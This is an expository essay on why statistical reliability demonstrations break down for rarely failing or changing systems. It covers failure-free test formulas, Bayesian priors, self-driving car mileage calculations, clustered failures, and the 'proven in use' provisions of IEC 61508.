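# Why statistical reliability demonstrations fail for systems whose behaviour keeps shifting

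## What a reliability demonstration is and what it assumes

A reliability demonstration is a test, or a period of real use, whose record supports a stated failure rate at a stated level of confidence. The procedure is to run the system for a long time, count its failures, and work out what claim the count supports. Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in England, has a software-based protection system that must act when the reactor enters a dangerous condition. Its designers had to show that this system would fail no more than once in every 1,000 times the plant needed it. Littlewood and Strigini (2022) recount in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor* that engineers eventually showed this with high confidence by statistical testing.

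Reliability demonstration has two limits that people often confuse. First, showing that failures are very rare takes more testing than anyone can carry out. Second, if a system changes during or after the test, the results are evidence about a system that no longer exists. More testing does not solve this second problem, which arises wherever developers keep updating a system or the system keeps learning in use.

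### Basic terms

The failure rate is the probability of failure per mile, hour or use, depending on the system's job. Engineers count failures per demand for a protection system that sits idle until an emergency, and per hour for aircraft flight controls, which work continuously. Exposure is the total miles, hours or uses over which someone has counted failures. The operational profile is the set of situations a system meets in use, with the frequency of each. The same model of van has a different profile as an ambulance than as a bakery's delivery vehicle. A version is one fixed state of the software, including any learned weights (the numbers a learning system adjusts in training), memory and settings that affect behaviour.

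Software does not wear out, but it still has a failure rate. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, explains that a program that fails on a particular input will fail on it every time until somebody removes the fault. What is uncertain is when such an input will next arrive. The failure rate therefore depends on both the program and its surroundings, and Littlewood notes that the reliability of one operating system can differ greatly from site to site.

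### The failure-free formula

Suppose that a system fails on each use with probability p, that p is the same for every use, and that the outcome of one use has no bearing on the next. Statisticians call such a sequence of trials a Bernoulli process. The chance of getting through one use without failure is 1 − p, the chance of getting through two is (1 − p) × (1 − p), and the chance of getting through n is (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one failure in n uses is what remains:

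C = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Now let p be the highest failure rate that the tester is willing to tolerate. If C comes to 0.95, a test of n uses would expose a system with that failure rate 95 times out of 100, and would expose a worse one more often still. When the test ends without a failure, the tester claims with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than p. Solving for n gives the length of test needed:

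n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

where ln is the natural logarithm. To show a failure rate of at most 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence, divide ln(0.05), which is −2.9957, by ln(0.999), which is −0.0010005. The answer is 2,994.2, so the tester needs 2,995 uses without a failure.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, and −ln(0.05) is almost exactly 3, so the formula simplifies to n ≈ 3/p. Conversely, n failure-free trials give a 95% confidence bound of about 3/n. The confidence bound is the highest failure rate consistent with the record at the chosen confidence. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend this shortcut to surgeons who report complication rates of zero. They credit it to the statistician Hanley, who published it in 1983, and advise using it for n above 30. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without cutting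 a bile duct can claim, at 95% confidence, that the risk is no more than about 3%.

| Highest failure rate claimed | Failure-free uses at 95% | Failure-free uses at 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 44 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

Claiming a failure rate ten times lower takes ten times as much testing, while raising confidence from 95% to 99% takes only about 50% more. A demonstration can still succeed with one failure, but a tester who plans from the start to allow one needs about 4,740 uses, rather than 2,995, to support the 1 in 1,000 claim at 95% confidence.

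### What the 95% means

The 95% describes the testing procedure. If the true failure rate were above 1 in 1,000, fewer than 5 in every 100 such tests would end without a failure. The 95% is not the probability that this particular system's failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, though specialists sometimes describe it that way. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, gloss 95% confidence as a better than 19-in-20 chance that the software meets its condition. Kalra and Paddock explain in a footnote to *Driving to Safety*, a study of self-driving cars, that they use "confidence level" instead of "probability" because, once the data are in, the interval either contains the true rate or does not.

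An invented example shows how much the two can differ. A buyer receives 100 systems from a careless supplier. Ninety of them fail slightly more often than once in 1,000 uses, and ten never fail. The buyer puts every one through the 2,995-use test. All ten good systems pass, and four or five of the bad ones pass by luck, so about 31% of the systems that met the 95% standard are bad.

To attach a probability to the system itself, one needs some belief about it from before the test, such as the buyer's knowledge that this supplier's products are mostly bad. Bayesian inference starts from that prior belief and revises it in the light of the test record. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, prefer this approach because it yields a probability for the event people care about, such as getting through the next 100 hours. For a system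 that has run t₀ hours without failure, they put the probability of a further t failure-free hours at

((b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t))^a

where a and b represent the observer's prior belief. For an observer who starts in a particular kind of complete ignorance this becomes t₀ / (t₀ + t). After 1,000 clean hours, such an observer gives the system a 91% chance of lasting another 100 hours and only an even chance of lasting another 1,000.

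Prior belief can dominate the result. Someone who can test for only a thousand hours but wants to show a median time to failure of a million must in effect believe in the million before the test begins. Littlewood and Strigini found that without very strong priors, Bayesian and classical answers generally agree to within a factor of ten. An observer who begins by treating every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely needs 2,994 failure-free uses to be 95% sure that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, only one fewer than the classical formula requires. This close agreement may be why people still misread "95% confidence".

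### Five premises

The step from a clean record to a claim about future use rests on five premises.

1. The system in the test is the system that people later use. A cook who tastes the soup and then adds salt has tasted a different soup. Littlewood's conservative rule is to treat a program after any fix as a new program and to count only the failure-free running since then, because the harm that a bad fix can do has no upper limit. Practice can be looser. In a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Ladkin (2015), in *Paper on Software Reliability and the Urn Model*, passed on anecdotal reports of developers who took the required number of hours from a standard's table and asked assessors for approval, in some cases for software that had been through many versions.

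2. The operational profile is the same in the test and in later use. An umbrella that has lasted a year in the desert has not shown that it keeps anyone dry. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the match must be identical, since near-identity is not enough. Some critical software has a maintenance mode that a special combination of inputs switches on, and in that mode it stops doing its normal job. The operating history from one site may contain no instance of that combination. At a new site where the combination turns up now and then, the software will fail now and then, although the inputs match the history in every other respect.

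3. The trials are independent, or the tester knows how they depend on one another. Ten looks at the same clock within a minute are one check of the clock. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, who reject most statistical claims about software, describe a program that adds one to a stored counter at every run and fails when the counter passes 65,535. After 65,535 clean runs, the 3/n shortcut gives a bound of about 1 in 22,000, and the next run is certain to fail. A tester who knows about the counter can start test runs from values spread over its whole range. For reactor protection systems, Littlewood and Strigini think independence plausible without such measures, since a year may separate one demand from the next.

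4. The tester recognises and counts failures by a rule fixed in advance. A goalkeeper who decides after the match which goals were fair can keep a perfect record. Ladkin and Littlewood require perfect detection, with no missed failures and no false alarms. The cost of falling short is easy to work out for missed failures: if the log catches only half of them, a clean log of n uses supports a bound of about 6/n where the tester believes it to be 3/n. Fixing the rule beforehand matters because a tester who has already seen a failure can usually find a reason to call it untypical.

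5. The exposure is large enough for the rate claimed. Nobody judges a roof by one dry weekend. For a claim of 1 in 1,000 the exposure is within reach of a determined test team, whereas Kalra and Paddock's figure for matching the fatality rate of American drivers is 275 million miles without a death.

A tester can check the fifth premise with simple arithmetic. The other four concern whether the evidence bears on the claim, which no arithmetic on the test record can settle. This matters for arguments about published mileage figures, because a calculation of the miles required takes the first four premises for granted. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, another mailing-list message, concedes that the assumption of an unchanging car in unchanging use is normally wrong, but still thinks the calculation useful as a best case. If a safety claim goes beyond the evidence even when every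 mile counts in full, it is certainly overoptimistic in real conditions, where some miles count for less.

### Random behaviour and shifting behaviour

None of these premises requires a system to do the same thing every time. The next throw of a die is unpredictable, but we can estimate how often a six comes up by throwing it enough times. The same is true of a program that uses a random-number generator and so gives different answers to the same request, as long as its probability of a wrong answer stays constant. A process whose probabilities do not change over time is called stationary. Conditions can also vary within the test. If brakes slip more often on wet roads, their measured failure rate is still usable, provided that it rains as often during the test as it will later.

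A reliability demonstration can mislead when the system's failure rate changes between uses. Imagine a system that fails once in 10,000 uses at first, and whose failure rate doubles after every 1,000 uses. It has about an even chance of completing the 2,995-use test without a failure, and so qualifying for the claim "at most 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence". After 10,000 uses it fails about one time in ten. A system with a constant failure rate of one in ten would have almost no chance of passing the test.

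The clean record in this example still bounds the average failure rate over the test. If the trials are independent, that bound is again about 3/n for a long run without failure, even when p varies from trial to trial. But the tester can no longer apply that average to the next use, because doing so requires p to stay constant.

Researchers disagree about how often p stays constant. Daniels and Tudor call the Bernoulli model "fundamentally flawed" for software because they think the chance of success is rarely the same at every run. One of their examples is a program that mishandles 29 February. Started on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without failure by 28 February 2020 and failed the next day. Ladkin (2022) replies in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process* that their examples do not meet the conditions for using the model. Littlewood and Strigini, in their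 2022 letter, call the date example a textbook sampling mistake, since the tester should have drawn test dates from all the dates on which the program would run. They add that more general models exist for cases in which p is not constant. The two sides partly agree, since Daniels and Tudor accept that the model may suit a simple safety interlock with no memory, and Littlewood and Strigini defend it for reactor protection on the ground that p stays roughly constant "over some extent of time".

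The reply about sampling works for the leap day because a tester in 2016 could look up every future date in a calendar. It works only when the tester can list, or at least sample from, the situations that lie ahead. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* covers the case where the failure probability p changes with time. The tester then has to estimate p separately for each moment of interest, by putting the system into a state that belongs to that moment and feeding it random inputs, which takes even more testing than a constant p does. A tester could in principle put a flight computer into the state it would be in at hour nine of a ten-hour mission, but could not do the same for a version that its developers have not yet written.

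## How much testing a rare failure needs when nothing changes

Under American aviation guidance, critical equipment on an airliner should cause a catastrophic failure less than once in a billion flying hours. This limit is reasonable. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a system that only just meets it has about a one in ten chance of failing catastrophically at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, and each aircraft carries many such systems. But no test can show that a system meets the limit, even if the system and its surroundings never change.

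### Life testing

Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, worked out how long such a test would take. Their method is life testing, in which the tester runs copies of a system under real conditions until some of them fail. Their example has a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. If that chance stays constant, the mean time to failure is ten hours divided by 10⁻⁹, or 10¹⁰ hours. With n copies running at once, and a test that stops at the r-th failure, the expected length of the test is

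D = μ × r / n

where μ is the mean time to failure. The shortest possible test stops at the first failure.

| Copies on test | Expected time to first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Butler and Finelli add that testers of such expensive equipment rarely have more than ten copies, and that stopping at the first failure leaves a very large risk of accepting a bad system or rejecting a good one. Waiting for a long run without failures is no quicker. Under Littlewood and Strigini's formula, an observer with no prior belief who wants a median time to failure of 10⁹ hours must first see 10⁹ hours without a failure. The aviation industry's guideline on software certification sets no numerical failure rate for software, because its drafters knew of no method that could give enough confidence in one.

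A tester can sometimes run a system faster than it runs in service. Butler and Finelli suppose that each test input takes a tenth of a second. A system that receives ten inputs a second in service would then need 1.14 million years of testing to meet the flight target. One that receives an input every hour would need 31.7 years, and one that receives an input every month would need 16 days. The slower systems need less testing because they receive so few inputs in ten hours that each can carry a much larger share of the permitted risk. Faster testing therefore helps with an emergency shutdown system, which rarely has to act, but not with flight controls, which receive ten or more inputs a second.

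Another idea is to build a very reliable system out of less reliable parts. Three teams write three programs for the same job, and the system takes the majority answer. If each program fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two programs will fail together about three times in 10¹² runs. The tester then only has to demonstrate the one-in-a-million rate for each program. Butler and Finelli object that nobody can justify assuming independence. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 separately written programs processed a million inputs, and they failed on the same inputs far more often than independent programs would. Programmers tend to make mistakes on the same hard cases. Measuring the joint failures directly again takes too long, since a tester could run the system for 100 years and probably miss a joint failure that occurs once in ten million hours.

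Engineers can also set a lower reliability target for the software. Littlewood and Strigini cite draft guidance for British nuclear inspectors under which nobody may assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) records that the software protection system at Sizewell B had a target of one failure in 1,000 demands, and that a hard-wired system with a target of one in 10,000 backs it up. If the two fail independently at these rates, they will fail together once in ten million demands. Tests can demonstrate each target, but the combined figure also depends on the argument for independence.

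### The mileage calculation for self-driving cars

Cars have an easier standard to meet than airliners. In 2013, 32,719 people died on American roads in nearly 3 trillion miles of driving, or 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. At 25 miles per hour, that is one death in about 3.7 million hours. Kalra and Paddock, of the American policy institute RAND, asked how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that their death rate is no higher.

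If the cars kill nobody during the test, the failure-free formula, with p = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ and 95% confidence, gives Kalra and Paddock's figure of 275 million miles. They calculate that 100 cars, a larger fleet than any they knew of, would take about 12.5 years to drive that far, running day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour. Google's 55 test cars had covered roughly 1.3 million miles by the end of 2015.

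The 275 million miles are a minimum, since real cars will have fatal crashes. A tester may then want to estimate the death rate, say to within 20%. When failures are independent, the uncertainty in a count of x failures is about √x, so the relative uncertainty is 1/√x. At 95% confidence the tester therefore needs

x = (1.96 / 0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths

and at 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, it takes 8.8 billion miles to observe 96 of them. The imagined fleet would need 400 years.

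Showing that the cars are better than human drivers takes longer still if the improvement is small. Let λ₀ be the human death rate and λ₁ the rate of the cars. The miles needed are

n = λ₁ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (λ₀ − λ₁))²

The value 1.645 corresponds to 95% confidence and 0.842 to 80% power, meaning the test will detect a real improvement four times out of five. For cars that are 20% safer than people, n is about 11.3 billion miles. Over that distance about 124 people would die at the human rate and about 99 at the cars' rate, and the tester has to tell these two numbers apart despite random variation in both. If the tester drops the power requirement and accepts an even chance of missing the improvement, 5 billion miles are enough. The formula squares the difference between the rates, so the distance depends heavily on how much safer the cars are. It is 215 billion miles for a 5% improvement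 and very roughly 1.1 billion for cars that halve the death rate.

The same calculations for injuries and crashes come out far smaller.

| What the tester wants to show, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no worse than the human one, after a test with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
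| The true rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% below the human one, with 80% power | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The tester needs 96 events to measure any of these rates to within 20%. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so 96 of them occur in about a seventieth of the distance.

Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers cannot prove the safety of their cars by driving them before release. After release, a commercial service with 2,000 cars, driving at the pace of the imagined fleet, would cover 275 million miles in about eight months. A large company could therefore collect the miles if it were allowed to release the cars first, and if all the miles counted as evidence about the same car.

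The RAND calculation assumes that the car has a single failure rate throughout. It also treats the human rate as a known constant, which Kalra and Paddock explain they did to get the smallest possible mileage. The human rate fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, partly because cars became better at protecting the people inside them. A 400-year test would therefore compare the cars with a human rate that was long out of date. Motorcyclists die at about 20 times the overall rate, so leaving them out would lower the human rate and lengthen the test. Allowing for uncertainty in the human rate would lengthen it further.

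### Criticism of the figures

A writer for Driverless Future, a website about self-driving cars, called the RAND argument untenable, partly because Kalra and Paddock counted deaths instead of fatal crashes. The objection is fair, since one crash can kill several people for reasons unrelated to the driver's skill. But fatal crashes are rarer than deaths, so counting them makes the required test longer. With 2015 data, the failure-free distance rises to 291 million miles.

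The writer's more important complaint is that Kalra and Paddock treat deaths, injuries and crashes as unrelated. A car that is much better than people at avoiding ordinary crashes is probably also better at avoiding fatal ones. If so, a tester can learn a good deal from crash rates, which take only a few million miles to measure. The writer concedes that the relation between minor and fatal crashes will differ between self-driving cars and people, but finds it hard to imagine a car that does well on one and badly on the other. Yet a car that rarely scrapes a bumper in town might fail to recognise a stationary lorry on a motorway at night. If a car has half as many crashes as human drivers but each is twice as likely to kill, its death rate is the same as theirs. Crash data can make a low death rate more plausible, but a numerical claim about deaths also needs the number of deaths per crash,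 which the tester can measure only by waiting for deaths.

The same article criticises miles as the unit of exposure. About a quarter of American driving takes place on interstate highways, but only about 12% of fatal accidents happen there, so a company that wants a large total can pick the easy miles. The article suggests counting hours of driving or intersections crossed instead. This is a useful correction to published totals, but it doesn't change the arithmetic of rare events. The article also points out that developers can repair a fault in every car at once after a single crash, so the failure rate is not constant, as the calculation assumes it is. Such repairs make a low death rate easier to reach, but they also make a claim about that rate harder to support.

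### Near-misses

Driverless Future recommends that testers count dangerous situations as well as accidents. Human drivers rarely report a swerve that ended harmlessly, but engineers can log and examine every mistake a self-driving car makes. Test drivers already provide some of this evidence. Kalra and Paddock describe how a trained operator takes over when a failure seems imminent, and how engineers later work out whether the car would have crashed without the takeover.

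Near-misses are frequent enough to measure quickly, but they give a death rate only if the tester also knows how often they end in death. Suppose that a fleet has a near-miss every 10,000 miles and that one near-miss in 10,000 ends in a death, which makes the death rate one per 100 million miles. A tester can measure the near-miss rate to within 20% in about a million miles, because that is enough to see 96 near-misses. Measuring the share that end in death is as hard as measuring the death rate itself, because the tester must see deaths to do it. Using the share for human drivers instead assumes that a computer recovers from near-misses as well as a person does.

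Near-miss counts are still useful without that second number. Engineers can use them to find what needs repair, and a sudden increase is a warning. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, consider the trend in operator takeovers valuable for planning but argue against basing safety decisions on it.

### Simulating danger

Most miles are uneventful and teach the tester little. In a simulator, the tester can skip them and present dangerous situations again and again. Kalra and Paddock list simulation and accelerated testing among the alternatives to road testing, but don't calculate how much driving either would save. To see how much simulation can save, suppose that a child runs out from between parked cars once in every million miles. A car would have to drive 30 billion miles to meet this situation 30,000 times, but a simulator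 can produce that many encounters quickly. If the car avoids the child every time, the 3/n rule gives a 95% confidence bound of one failure in 10,000 such encounters. Multiplying by the frequency of the encounters gives at most one such collision per 10 billion miles, about 1% of the human death rate.

The saving depends on three assumptions. The tester must know how often the situation arises, which requires real driving. The simulated child, street and camera images must affect the software as real ones would. And the bound covers only this one danger, so a claim about all deaths requires a list of every dangerous situation that contributes noticeably to them. Simulation will not reveal a situation missing from that list, however many miles are run.

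By 2020 Waymo, the successor to Google's self-driving project, had driven more than 20 million miles on roads and more than 10 billion in simulation, according to Zhao and colleagues. The simulated total far exceeds the RAND figure of 275 million miles and would be enough if simulated miles counted the same as real ones, but Zhao and colleagues give simulation weight only to the extent that people can trust it. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), reviewing their own argument after 20 years in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, found the same pattern in software testing generally. Fast, cheap computers had made very long tests feasible, and the main doubts were now about the equipment that runs the tests and the test oracle, the program that decides whether each answer is right.

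### Software that a tester can measure

Some software is simple enough for these doubts to be manageable. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, describes a test of a control program then in service with the British armed forces. His team's equipment ran 320 tests a second on each processor core, and most of that time went on checking the answers against a formal specification. Claiming a failure rate of one in a million at 99% confidence requires 4.61 million tests without a failure, which a 32-core machine would finish in under eight minutes.

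The same machine could test some programs completely. A program that takes three whole numbers between 0 and 255 and three yes-or-no flags has about 134 million possible inputs, and the machine would try them all in less than four hours. After trying every input, a tester no longer needs to know how often each one occurs in service, provided that the program keeps no memory between runs.

Ashmore does not claim that the method suits all software. For a program that runs continuously, testers must count hours instead of separate inputs, so the 4.61 million tests become 4.61 million hours. The tests also cannot reveal a mistake in the requirements, and unless they are exhaustive, they must still match the operational profile.

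He wants a number for a practical reason. Suppose a system fails if a valve fails, or if a program and its mechanical backup both fail. The valve fails once in 100,000 uses and the backup once in 100. Engineers who assume that the program practically never fails will spend their money on the valve. But if the program fails once in 100 uses, it and its backup fail together once in 10,000, ten times as often as the valve, so the engineers should spend the money on the program and its backup instead. Even a rough estimate of the program's failure rate would prevent this mistake.

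Littlewood and Strigini think the limit on how reliable anyone can show software to be depends on the particular system and on how much evidence its testers can practically collect. In 2011 they denied having set a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands, though other engineers sometimes attribute one to them.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

The RAND calculation uses only the test record. Engineers usually have some belief about a car's safety before it reaches the road, because they have inspected, analysed and simulated it. Bayesian inference can include that belief, but the usual version requires a complete prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. Few assessors can justify that much detail. Zhao and colleagues use conservative Bayesian inference, in which assessors state only the beliefs they can defend. The method then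 searches all the prior distributions that fit those beliefs and uses the one that gives the least confidence.

In their main example, the developers aim for a car 100 times safer than human drivers, with a death rate ε of 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ per mile. The assessor has prior confidence θ that the car meets this target, and is certain that no car can do better than one death in 10¹⁵ miles, because tyres and engines sometimes fail. The claim to support is that the car is at least as safe as human drivers, so p is 1.09 × 10⁻⁸. If nobody dies in the test, the least favourable prior puts probability θ on a car that only just meets the target, and the rest on a car only just worse than human drivers, which is the hardest kind of bad car to expose. Their result then simplifies to approximately

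n = ln[ (c / (1 − c)) × ((1 − θ) / θ) ] / (p − ε)

where c is the confidence that the assessor wants to reach. For c = 95%, an assessor who starts with 90% confidence in the target needs 69 million miles without a death. One who starts with 10% needs 476 million. By the same formula, a starting confidence of 50% requires about 273 million, almost exactly the RAND figure, and a starting confidence of 95% requires no driving at all.

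So most of the confidence comes from the prior belief. Someone who is 90% sure that a car is 100 times safer than human drivers is already at least 90% sure that it is as safe as they are, and the 69 million miles raise this to 95%. The result therefore depends on whether anyone can justify the initial 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this confidence could come from a simple safety system, separate from the car's learned software, that can stop the car and that engineers can check by conventional means.

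A developer's track record is weaker evidence. Littlewood and Strigini show that if a development method has succeeded in all n of its past projects, an observer with no other information should put the chance that the next one succeeds at (n + 1) / (n + 2). Reaching 90% therefore takes eight successes in eight projects. Confirming by driving that even one earlier car met a target of 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ deaths per mile would take about 27 billion miles without a death.

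Deaths during the test remove the advantage. Suppose one death occurs in a test of whether the death rate is below 4.12 × 10⁻⁹ per mile, a little over a third of the human rate. An assessor who began by treating every rate as equally likely needs 1.15 billion miles to support the claim. The conservative method needs 3.88 billion, even with 90% prior confidence that the car meets the target. Its least favourable prior now assumes that a car meeting the target has the lowest possible death rate, one in 10¹⁵ miles, so a death is strong evidence against the car meeting the target. Raising that assumed minimum to one death in 10¹² miles reduces the requirement to about 2.2 billion miles.

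The method also has a limit when the assessor's only belief is about the target ε, because no amount of driving will then support a claim that the rate is below ε. All these figures describe one unchanged car on unchanged roads, although Zhao and colleagues also have a model for carry-over from an older version.

### When one trial affects the next

Failures often come in clusters. Sudden bad weather may cause a car to make several mistakes in a row, or an error may corrupt a program's memory so that its next answers are wrong too. Klotz's simple 1973 model describes such clustering with two numbers, the overall failure rate x and the probability λ that the trial after a failure also fails. If λ equals x, the trials are independent.

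Under this model, the chance of n uses without a failure is approximately e^(−(1 − λ)xn) when x is small. The failure-free test for a rate of p at 95% confidence therefore needs about 3 / ((1 − λ)p) uses. If half of all failures follow another failure, the test must be twice as long as it would be without clustering, and if nine in ten do, it must be ten times as long. The overall failure rate is the same, but the failures arrive in fewer, longer bursts, so a test can easily fall between two of them. A tester who has seen no failures cannot estimate λ from the test results, so its value has to come from knowledge of how the system works.

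Salako and Zhao use conservative Bayesian inference to show how a small doubt about whether trials are independent affects an assessor's confidence. In one example, the assessor wants to show a failure rate below one in 10,000 demands, and allows a 5% chance that failures cluster and a 5% chance that they tend to alternate with successes. As tests without failures accumulate, confidence at first rises almost as it would if the trials were known to be independent, then levels off and eventually falls towards zero.

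The fall makes sense because even a good system has some small failure rate, so an extremely long clean record from one would be surprising. It would not be surprising from a bad system whose failures all come in a single unbroken run, because if such a system starts without failing, it keeps working for the whole test. With a failure rate of one in 10,000, it has a 99.99% chance of passing a test of any length. Clean results therefore make this explanation relatively more likely as the test goes on. Salako and Zhao mention more ordinary versions of the same worry, such as tests that are too easy or a test oracle that overlooks failures.

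A few failures can help here. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) applies the method to self-driving cars, where a fatal failure followed by a safe mile rules out the single unbroken run. Confidence can then climb towards certainty, though each further failure adds a great many miles to the test, and consecutive failures add more than isolated ones. Confidence can also stay high if the system may be free of faults. If an assessor gives a protection system a 70% chance of being perfect and a 5% chance of clustered failures, confidence will level off at about 93% in the worst case.

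These results assume a constant overall failure rate. Salako and Zhao acknowledge that their model cannot represent software updates, which may remove or add faults.

### Rarity and change are separate problems

Butler and Finelli conclude in a footnote that if estimating a constant failure rate is impossible, nobody should expect to be able to estimate a changing one, which takes more testing. This is right for the targets they had in mind, where testing a system that never changes already takes 10,000 copies and 114 years.

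The inference adds nothing when an unchanging system is easy to test. Suppose a program answers 1,000 requests a day and is updated every Monday, the kind of request stays the same, and someone checks every answer. Showing a failure rate below 1 in 100 at 95% confidence takes 299 correct answers, which the tester has before Monday evening. Showing a rate below 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995, which the tester has on Wednesday. Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 takes 29,956, or about 30 days of answers, and by then the program has changed four times.

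The last test fails because of the weekly updates, since a month without them would be enough to complete it. The updates also limit the easier claims. On Wednesday the tester can say that this week's program fails less than once in 1,000 requests, but only until the next Monday's update. Checking a million answers a day would tell the tester much more about this week's program but nothing directly about next week's. Extending even the 1 in 100 claim past Monday requires a reason to believe that the update will not make the program much worse. That reason has to come from outside the test record, for example from knowing what the developers changed.

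More exposure, a well-founded prior belief or a good simulator can each help when a failure is rare. If the system changes, though, the tester first has to establish how long the failure rate stays the same. This is easier with weekly updates, which have dates, than with changes in the weather, the traffic or the people who use the system, which often don't.

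## When the surroundings change and the system does not

A program's failure rate depends on its surroundings as well as its code, so the rate can change even if the code stays the same. Littlewood and Strigini warn that nobody can use test results from one environment to predict a program's reliability in another, because there is no known way to measure the stress an environment puts on software.

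For many mechanical products, engineers can measure how severe the conditions of use are. A bridge that carries 40 tonnes will carry 10, so testers can overload it once and trust it under lighter traffic. Software, however, fails on particular combinations of events, and a program that copes with a large number may fail on a small one. There is also no accepted measure of how similar two software development jobs are. Littlewood and Strigini ask how similar, if at all, building a system that lands an aircraft automatically is to building one that carries out the pilot's steering commands, and find that nobody can answer.

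### How far a new profile can move the failure rate

Even without a measure of stress, there is a limit to how much a change of profile can do. Let p(s) be the frequency of situation s in the old profile, q(s) its frequency in the new one, and f(s) the probability that the system fails in that situation. The system is frozen, so f(s) stays the same, and

old failure rate = Σ p(s) f(s)

new failure rate = Σ q(s) f(s)

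where Σ means adding up over all situations. The total variation distance between two profiles is the largest difference in probability that they give to any event, an event being any set of situations. Suppose that a delivery van spends 70% of its trips in town, 25% on motorways and 5% in snow, and after a change of route the shares are 60%, 30% and 10%. Town trips have fallen by 10 percentage points, the other two together have risen by 10, and no other grouping has changed by more. The distance is 0.1.

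The change in the failure rate is Σ (q(s) − p(s)) f(s). Since f(s) lies between 0 and 1, the rate rises most if the system always fails in the situations that have become more common and never fails in the others. The rise then equals the extra probability of those situations, which is the total variation distance. The same reasoning limits a fall, so

|new failure rate − old failure rate| ≤ total variation distance

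The worst case can occur if the new site differs from the old one only in the input combination that switches the software into maintenance mode. The failure rate then rises by almost exactly the distance between the two profiles.

The bound is not much help for the van. If the van's software failed on one trip in 1,000 before, it may now fail on up to about one trip in ten. For rare failures the bound is useless. Suppose a tester has shown a death rate of 1 in 100 million miles and wants to be sure that it has no more than doubled. The tester must then know that the profile has moved by no more than 1 in 100 million. By the 3/n rule, showing at 95% confidence that just one particular new situation is that rare takes 300 million miles in the new surroundings. A tester who had driven the car that far could count the deaths without needing the old record.

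A very small change in surroundings can therefore do great harm. A car might move to a region where one mile in a million brings a situation it has never met, and the rest are just like the miles it drove before. If it handles the new situation fatally one time in ten, that adds 10⁻⁷ deaths per mile, about nine times the human rate of 1.09 × 10⁻⁸. Before the move, the car might have passed the RAND test of 275 million miles without a death. The same test after the move would include about 275 of the new situations and 27 deaths. Yet in a cautious trial of 100,000 miles in the new region, the car would have a 90% chance of never meeting the situation.

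Some changes of profile are also more likely to reduce reliability than others. Daniels and Tudor point out that software errors tend to lie at the limits and boundaries of a program's inputs, so when extreme values become more common, the program runs more often on inputs that are more likely to trigger errors.

### "Proven in use"

Engineers face this problem whenever they want to use a component with a good service record in a new safety system. IEC 61508, the main international standard for electronic safety systems, sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels. A function that works continuously must fail dangerously less than once in 100,000 hours at the lowest level, SIL 1, and less than once in 100 million hours at the highest, SIL 4. The 61508 Association's *Proven-in-Use Policy* (2023) explains that engineers may use a component not assessed under these standards only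 if it is "proven in use" or, under the related standard IEC 61511, has a history of "prior use". The car industry's ISO 26262 offers a similar route, according to Analog Devices' *The Math Behind Proven in Use*.

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which publishes the standard, has long attached conditions to this route. In part 7 of an earlier edition, the IEC (2000) listed an unchanged specification, at least a year of service, no safety-related failures and enough operating time for the level claimed. All the experience had to relate to a known demand profile, so engineers had to know which functions the service history had exercised. Years of trouble-free service don't prove a routine for detecting hardware faults, for example, if no hardware fault has occurred. The IEC also warned that a service history would rarely be enough on its own. In a later specification for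 software, the IEC (2016) limited the route to SIL 1 and SIL 2.

These conditions concern the old use. The requirement that the new use match it is vaguer. Ladkin (2013), in *Assessing Critical SW as “Proven in Use”*, objects that part 3 of the standard required only "sufficiently similar" use. He illustrates the danger with an invented supplier of temperature sensors. A hundred sensors have run the same software for up to a year, for a total of over half a million hours without failure. The plants they work in are normally at about 100°C. Occasionally something goes wrong and the temperature jumps to 500°C, after which the operators shut the plant down and restart it.

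A new customer's plant reaches such temperatures for a few hours every day. This is within the sensor's specification, so an assessor accepts the two uses as similar. The new sensors also contain newer support chips, which raise more error signals in extreme conditions. When four errors arrive together, the software writes them to a log that is slightly too small, and crashes after a few such bursts. In the old plants, a shutdown had always cleared the log before the software crashed. In the new plant, the sensor fails about once every two weeks.

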